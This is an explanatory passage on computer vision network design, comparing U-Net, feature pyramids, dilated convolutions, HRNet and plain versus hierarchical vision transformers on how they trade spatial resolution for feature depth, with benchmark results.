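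The readability test matters less when the downstream system is large or can change the encoder. A decoder can combine the final features with earlier, finer ones, and a larger connector recovered most of the missing performance in one of Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's encoders. Fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network, can rearrange the features. With frozen features, the last layer of Perception Encoder was far behind DINOv2 at detecting objects. After fine-tuning on COCO, a standard detection dataset, it scored 57.0 and DINOv2 scored 57.2. The version of Perception Encoder retrained for spatial tasks scored 57.8, less than one point above the original, although the same retraining had added almost 19 points to tracking with frozen last-layer features.

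On LVIS, a detection dataset with more than a thousand categories, the retrained version kept a larger lead, 54.2 against 51.9. Many LVIS categories have only a few examples, which may give fine-tuning less data to learn from. Fine-tuning also needs labelled pictures and the computing power to update the whole network. An engineer who has neither, or who needs one frozen encoder for several tasks, still has to choose a layer. The best layer for one task can be a poor choice for another.

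## Networks that restore spatial resolution or never reduce it

A network can identify both an object's category and its exact outline by combining late, coarse layers with early, fine ones, or by keeping a fine grid throughout. These designs also help test whether networks need to trade resolution for depth. If a network that keeps a fine grid does as well for the same computation, the usual pyramid is a convention and not a necessity.

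### U-Net

Suppose a network has to outline a cell in a row of eight pixels. An early channel marks every edge, whether or not it belongs to a cell. A late channel responds to cells but has only two positions, one for each half of the row.

```
early edge channel             0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1
late cell channel              0       1
late channel, enlarged         0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
sum                            0 1 0 0 1 2 1 2
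after a bias of −1 and ReLU    0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1
```

The result contains only the cell's two edges, each at its exact position. The early channel alone also contains the stray edge on the left, and the late channel alone shows only that the cell is somewhere in the right half.

*U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced a network for microscope images that reduces spatial resolution and then restores it. The best earlier method classified each pixel separately, using a patch of the image around it. Larger patches gave more context but needed more pooling, which made the location less precise.

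The first half of U-Net is an ordinary convolutional network. At each level it applies two 3×3 convolutions, then halves the height and width of the grid and doubles the channels. The second half reverses this, and its first step works as follows:

1. The coarsest map has 28×28 positions and 1,024 channels. The network enlarges it to 56×56 and halves the channels to 512.
2. It takes the 64×64 map with 512 channels from the first half, crops it to 56×56, and attaches it as 512 extra channels.
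3. Two 3×3 convolutions combine the 1,024 channels into 512.

The attached copy is called a skip connection. After four such steps, the grid is back at pixel resolution and has 64 channels. A layer of 1×1 filters then turns the channels at each pixel into a category.

U-Net won two parts of a 2015 cell-tracking challenge with very few training images. In one part, it trained on 35 partly labelled images and reached 92% overlap with the correct regions, compared with 83% for the runner-up. In the other, it trained on 20 and reached 77.5%, compared with 46%. But Ronneberger and colleagues also trained on randomly distorted copies of the images and gave extra weight to the narrow gaps between touching cells. They didn't test the network without its skip connections, so the results don't show how much those connections contributed.

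### Feature pyramids

Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, did test the parts separately. A detector has to find objects of very different sizes, and in an ordinary network the fine maps hold only simple features. Their design passes the late features down to every finer map. For a 224×224 picture and ResNet-50, the steps are:

```
stage output     after 1×1 filters     add                        merged map
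7×7×2,048        7×7×256               nothing                    7×7×256
14×14×1,024      14×14×256             the 7×7 map, enlarged      14×14×256
28×28×512        28×28×256             the 14×14 map, enlarged    28×28×256
56×56×256        56×56×256             the 28×28 map, enlarged    56×56×256
```

Enlarging a map copies each value into a 2×2 block. After three enlargements, one value from the 7×7 map covers an 8×8 block of the 56×56 map. It adds the same amount at all 64 positions, so any differences between them come from the finer stages. A 3×3 convolution then smooths each merged map. The same small detector runs on all the maps, detecting large objects on the coarse ones and small objects on the fine ones.

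Lin and colleagues measured how many objects in COCO images the first part of the detector found with 1,000 candidate boxes per image. In COCO, an object is small if it covers less than 32×32 pixels.

| Maps available to the detector | All objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| One map, one position per 16 pixels | 48.3 | 32.0 |
| One map, one position per 32 pixels | 44.9 | 25.3 |
| Full pyramid | 56.3 | 44.9 |
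| Pyramid without the enlarged coarse maps | 49.5 | 30.5 |
| Pyramid without the maps from earlier stages | 46.1 | 26.5 |
| Only the finest merged map | 51.3 | 35.1 |

The whole gain on small objects is lost if the network uses only simple features with precise positions, or only enlarged late features with imprecise positions. In the complete detector, the average precision (a score for how well the predicted boxes match the true ones) rose from 31.6 to 33.9. It rose from 13.2 to 17.8 for small objects but fell from 47.1 to 45.8 for large ones.

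### Dilated convolution

U-Net and the feature pyramid restore resolution after reducing it. Dilated convolution avoids some of the loss by spreading a filter's weights apart. With a dilation of 2, the filter −1, 0, 1 applies to every second position, so it spans five positions with the same three weights.

Dilating a layer's filters by a factor of d multiplies the amount the layer adds to the receptive field by d. Three layers of 3×3 filters with dilations 1, 2 and 4 have receptive fields of 3, 7 and 15, whereas ordinary filters would reach 3, 5 and 7. *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions* (Yu and Koltun, 2015) adapted VGG-16 to segmentation by removing its last two pooling layers and dilating the later filters to make up for the lost receptive field. The adapted network's predicted regions had a 67.6% overlap with the correct ones, compared with about 62% for two earlier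 adaptations of VGG-16 that kept more of its pooling.

They then added a module of dilated layers that kept a 64×64 grid throughout. A version with 21 channels in every layer raised the overlap on another test from 69.8% to 71.3%, and one whose channels grew from 42 to 672 reached 72.1%. Increasing feature depth can thus help even when the layers lose no resolution, although the larger module also had far more weights.

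In *Dilated Residual Networks*, Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017) tested the trade more directly on classification. They removed the strides from the last two stages of a ResNet and dilated the filters that followed. The network kept the same layers and number of weights, but its final grid was 28×28 instead of 7×7.

| Layers | ImageNet error, 7×7 grid | ImageNet error, 28×28 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30.4% | 28.0% |
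| 34 | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 24.0% | 22.9% |

LeCun and colleagues thought that the precise positions of features could harm character recognition. But on photographs, keeping more positions improved classification. Yu and colleagues suggest that a coarse grid can lose small or thin objects, such as a tripod, in the background.

Keeping a finer grid takes much more computation and memory. A 3×3 layer with 512 input and output channels takes 115.6 million multiplications on a 7×7 grid and 1.85 billion on a 28×28 grid, where it also stores 16 times as many values. By a rough count of blocks, the dilated 50-layer network needs about five times the computation of an ordinary ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-101 needs only about twice the computation of a ResNet-50 and has a lower error than the dilated network, 22.4%. For classification, extra computation therefore helps more when used for depth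 than for resolution. The finer grid helped more in segmentation, where a 42-layer dilated network beat a ResNet-101 on street scenes by more than 4 points.

Dilation also leaves a visible grid in two-dimensional output because it spreads each active position into several with gaps between them. In one dimension, for example, a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and a dilation of 2 turns one active position into three. Yu and colleagues removed the grid by replacing an early max-pooling layer and adding layers with smaller dilations at the end, which made the network deeper. Even these networks shrank their feature maps eightfold in each direction before any dilation, because the hardware of 2017 could not handle full resolution.

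### Parallel streams

HRNet, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe in *Deep High-Resolution Representation Learning for Visual Recognition*, processes an image on fine and coarse grids in parallel. It first reduces the image to a quarter of its height and width, then keeps one stream of convolutions at that resolution to the end of the network. Along the way it adds three more streams, each with half the resolution and twice the channels of the one before. Every few layers, each stream receives the sum of all the streams' feature maps, which the network first resizes to that stream's resolution.

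The doubling rule from ResNet keeps the arithmetic manageable because each stream needs about the same amount per layer, so four streams need about four times as much as one. Using the coarsest stream's channel count on the finest grid instead would take 64 times as much arithmetic as one stream. Memory grows more than arithmetic does. If the finest stream has C channels, the four streams together store 5,880 × C values per layer for a 224×224 image, 15 times as many as the coarsest stream alone.

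On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, HRNet did better than dilated networks with much less arithmetic:

| Network | Billions of operations | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| UNet++, a successor of U-Net | 749 | 75.5% |
| Dilated ResNet-101 | 1,662 | 75.7% |
| DeepLabv3, also dilated | 1,779 | 78.5% |
| HRNet, 40 channels in the finest stream | 493 | 80.2% |

HRNet shows that a network can build complex features while keeping its fine grid. It also uses three coarser grids, so it doesn't show that coarse grids are unnecessary.

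### The plain vision transformer

A standard vision transformer trades spatial resolution for feature depth in one step, before detecting any features. It cuts a 224×224 colour picture into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, which a learned linear map turns into 768 features. The picture and the first layer hold the same number of values, 150,528, as in space-to-depth downsampling. The network also adds a learned code for each patch's position.

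Each later block applies attention across the patches, then uses a small fully connected network to recombine the channels within each patch. The grid stays at 14×14 and the feature depth at 768 until the end. A backbone, the part of a system that extracts features, is called plain if it keeps the same resolution throughout, as here, and hierarchical if its resolution falls from stage to stage.

Hierarchical transformers soon brought back the pyramid. The best known, Swin, starts with 4×4-pixel patches and merges each 2×2 block of neighbours between stages, which gives it the same four grid sizes as ResNet-50. It also restricts attention to small windows, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than the square of that number.

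### Plain against hierarchical

Li, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*, asked whether a detector needs a hierarchical backbone. Their detector, ViTDet, takes only the last map of a plain transformer and enlarges or pools it to make maps at other resolutions. With a large transformer, average precision was 51.2 without this pyramid of maps and 54.6 with it. Merging in maps from earlier layers, as Lin and colleagues had done, gave no further gain. A detector seems to need maps at several resolutions, but the backbone doesn't have to produce them.

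A 1024×1024 image has 4,096 patches, so comparing all of them in every block takes a lot of computation. ViTDet compares patches within windows of 14×14 patches in most blocks and compares all patches in only four. Comparing all patches in all 24 blocks added just 0.5 points and took 2.4 times the training memory.

Li and colleagues then ran plain and hierarchical backbones in the same detector:

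| Backbone | Layout | Pretraining | Average precision | Trillions of operations | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | hierarchical | labels | 52.4 | 1.1 | 81 ms |
| MViTv2-L | hierarchical | labels | 53.6 | 1.3 | 173 ms |
| MViTv2-H | hierarchical | labels | 54.1 | 2.9 | 338 ms |
| ViT-L | plain | hidden patches | 55.6 | 1.9 | 132 ms |
| ViT-H | plain | hidden patches | 56.7 | 3.4 | 189 ms |

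The plain networks scored higher, but they were also pretrained differently, by reconstructing hidden patches. Li and colleagues' other experiments help separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. When pretrained on labels, ViT-L scored 50.6, or roughly 51.6 with the position encoding used in the table, which is below both Swin-L and MViTv2-L. When pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches, MViTv2-L scored 54.9, only 0.7 points behind ViT-L, with about a third fewer operations. Most of the plain backbone's lead therefore came from its pretraining.

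The layout does affect how well that pretraining works. It raised the plain ViT-L by 4 points over pretraining with labels, but the hierarchical MViTv2-L by only 1.3. Part of the difficulty, according to *AFFMAE* (Smerkous and Wang, 2026), is that the method saves computation by leaving the hidden patches out of the encoder, while merging 2×2 blocks assumes a complete grid. On the paper's microscope images, hierarchical transformers using existing workarounds did worse on small, thin structures than plain-style networks.

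Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built hierarchical and plain versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from the same kind of block and trained both on ImageNet labels. With about 4.5 billion operations, the hierarchical version reached 82.1% classification accuracy and the plain one 79.7%. With about 16 billion, the figures were 83.8% and 82.0%. For the same amount of arithmetic and this kind of training, the hierarchical version was about 2 points more accurate.

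Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *VisionHOPE* (2026) builds one design in both layouts but mainly compares each version with networks of the same layout. *Beyond Classification* (Banerjee, Teimoury and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on detecting dividing cells in tissue images. Its best frozen plain transformer, pretrained on a huge collection of such images, had an F1 score (which combines missed cells and false alarms) of 0.77. A ResNet-50 scored 0.79 when fully trained for the task and 0.75 when frozen. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the networks' pretraining differed.

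*ViTrail* (2026) calls plain backbones common in dense prediction, meaning tasks that need an output at every position, and gives the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model as an example. But *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) reports that large pretrained plain transformers remain less effective on such tasks because their features mostly describe the whole image. This explanation is consistent with the Perception Encoder, whose features were improved by retraining with a different objective on the same grid.

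### What smaller patches buy

A plain transformer can also have a finer grid if it starts with smaller patches. The cost rises steeply, as these figures for a 224×224 picture show:

| Patch width | Patches | Comparisons in one full attention step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 196 | 38,416 |
| 8 pixels | 784 | 614,656 |
| 4 pixels | 3,136 | 9,834,496 |

Woehrer (2026), in *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring*, found that finer spatial resolution helps in judging how symmetric a picture is about a given axis. The paper tested whether 13 methods ranked the true axis above slightly shifted or rotated ones. Convolutional networks did best with features from their early or middle stages. Plain transformers with 16-pixel patches did poorly and partly recovered with smaller patches. Woehrer concludes that they did poorly because they lacked access to medium-sized detail, not because they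 lacked a hierarchy.

A hierarchical transformer needs less computation to process 4-pixel patches because it handles them in early stages, with few channels and local attention. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) lists the change from 16-pixel to 4-pixel patches as one of the two main improvements that hierarchical transformers made.

### Learned grouping and upsampling

Pooling and strides divide an image into equal squares regardless of its content. For example, a row of four values might be 1, 1, 1, 9, where the 9 belongs to a different object. Averaging in pairs gives 1 and 5, and enlarging the result gives 1, 1, 5, 5, which moves the boundary between the objects. If the layer instead averages the first three values and leaves the 9 alone, it keeps 1 and 9, and it can restore the original row exactly from a record of the groups.

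Brasó, Ošep and Leal-Taixé (2025), in *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers*, built a downsampling layer that learns such groups. It starts from the output of an ordinary strided convolution, which has a quarter as many positions as the input. The layer then compares each input position with the nearest output positions, divides the input among them in shares that add up to 1, and updates each output with the weighted average of the inputs assigned to it. It does this three times. In the last stage of the network, any input can join any output, so one output position can represent a whole object. To return to full resolution, the network uses the same shares in reverse.

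The table gives the overlap on ADE20K, a set of scenes with 150 categories. Both networks reduce the grid by the same amount.

| Added decoder | Strided convolution | Learned grouping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 49.7% |
| One that merges several resolutions | 47.4% | 49.7% |
| Full Mask2Former decoder | 49.1% | 51.3% |

Much of the damage that people attribute to low resolution thus comes from the fixed squares. A decoder can repair most of it, but grouping still scores about 2 points higher even with the strongest decoder, and it adds 5–10% more operations and weights to the backbone.

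This requires training a new backbone, but other methods sharpen the features of an existing one without changing it. FeatUp, which Fu, Hamilton and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the frozen network on several slightly altered copies of a picture and looks for a fine map that would produce all the resulting coarse maps. In the row above, the pairs average 1 and 5, and shifting by one step gives the average of the middle pair, 1. The row 1, 1, 1, 9 fits all three averages, but so does 0, 2, 0, 10. The method therefore needs another source of information, and one version uses the edges in the picture itself. An upsampler of this kind can place a frozen feature more precisely, but only if the network computed that feature.

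### What remains of the case for a pyramid

Networks can build a hierarchy of features without reducing spatial resolution. In plain transformers, features progress from stripes to object parts on a grid of constant size, and the dilated networks classified more accurately with less downsampling. Designers still give reasons for reducing resolution in stages, and the comparisons weaken some of those reasons more than others.

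Ramachandran and colleagues argue that dense tasks need fine maps for boundaries and coarse maps for categories. ViTDet meets that need by making the maps after the backbone has finished. A hierarchical design may also help a network encode position. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) found that the features of PVT, a hierarchical transformer, encode a patch's position surprisingly well, and attributes this to the hierarchy. But PVT also shrinks its grid with strided convolutions, which a plain transformer lacks. These may explain the result, since Islam and colleagues had shown that convolutional networks can encode position in their channels.

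Saving computation is the reason for reducing resolution that holds up best. *Multi-view Pyramid Transformer* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from as many as 128 photographs of 960×540 pixels in under a second. Those photographs contain about a million patches 8 pixels wide. The network merges them into patches 16 and then 32 pixels wide, while its channels grow from 256 to 512 to 1,024. It compares patches across all the photographs only after the second merge, which takes about 1/256 as many comparisons as comparing the original patches would. Kang and colleagues also argue that attention spread over too many patches becomes diluted and less accurate, so merging patches might also improve accuracy when the input is very long.

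*Cross-Stage Attention Propagation for Efficient Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, 2026) describes a small decoder that computes attention once, on the coarsest map, and reuses the pattern on two finer ones. It scored 42.9% on ADE20K with 7% fewer operations than a version that computed attention separately at every resolution, which scored 43.1%. When the decoder computed the pattern on the finest of the three maps instead, it needed more computation and was less accurate.

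A network that needs fewer operations isn't always faster. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the plain ViT-H needed more arithmetic than the hierarchical MViTv2-H but ran in little more than half the time, because its simpler blocks suit the hardware better. Swin-L was faster than both but less accurate.
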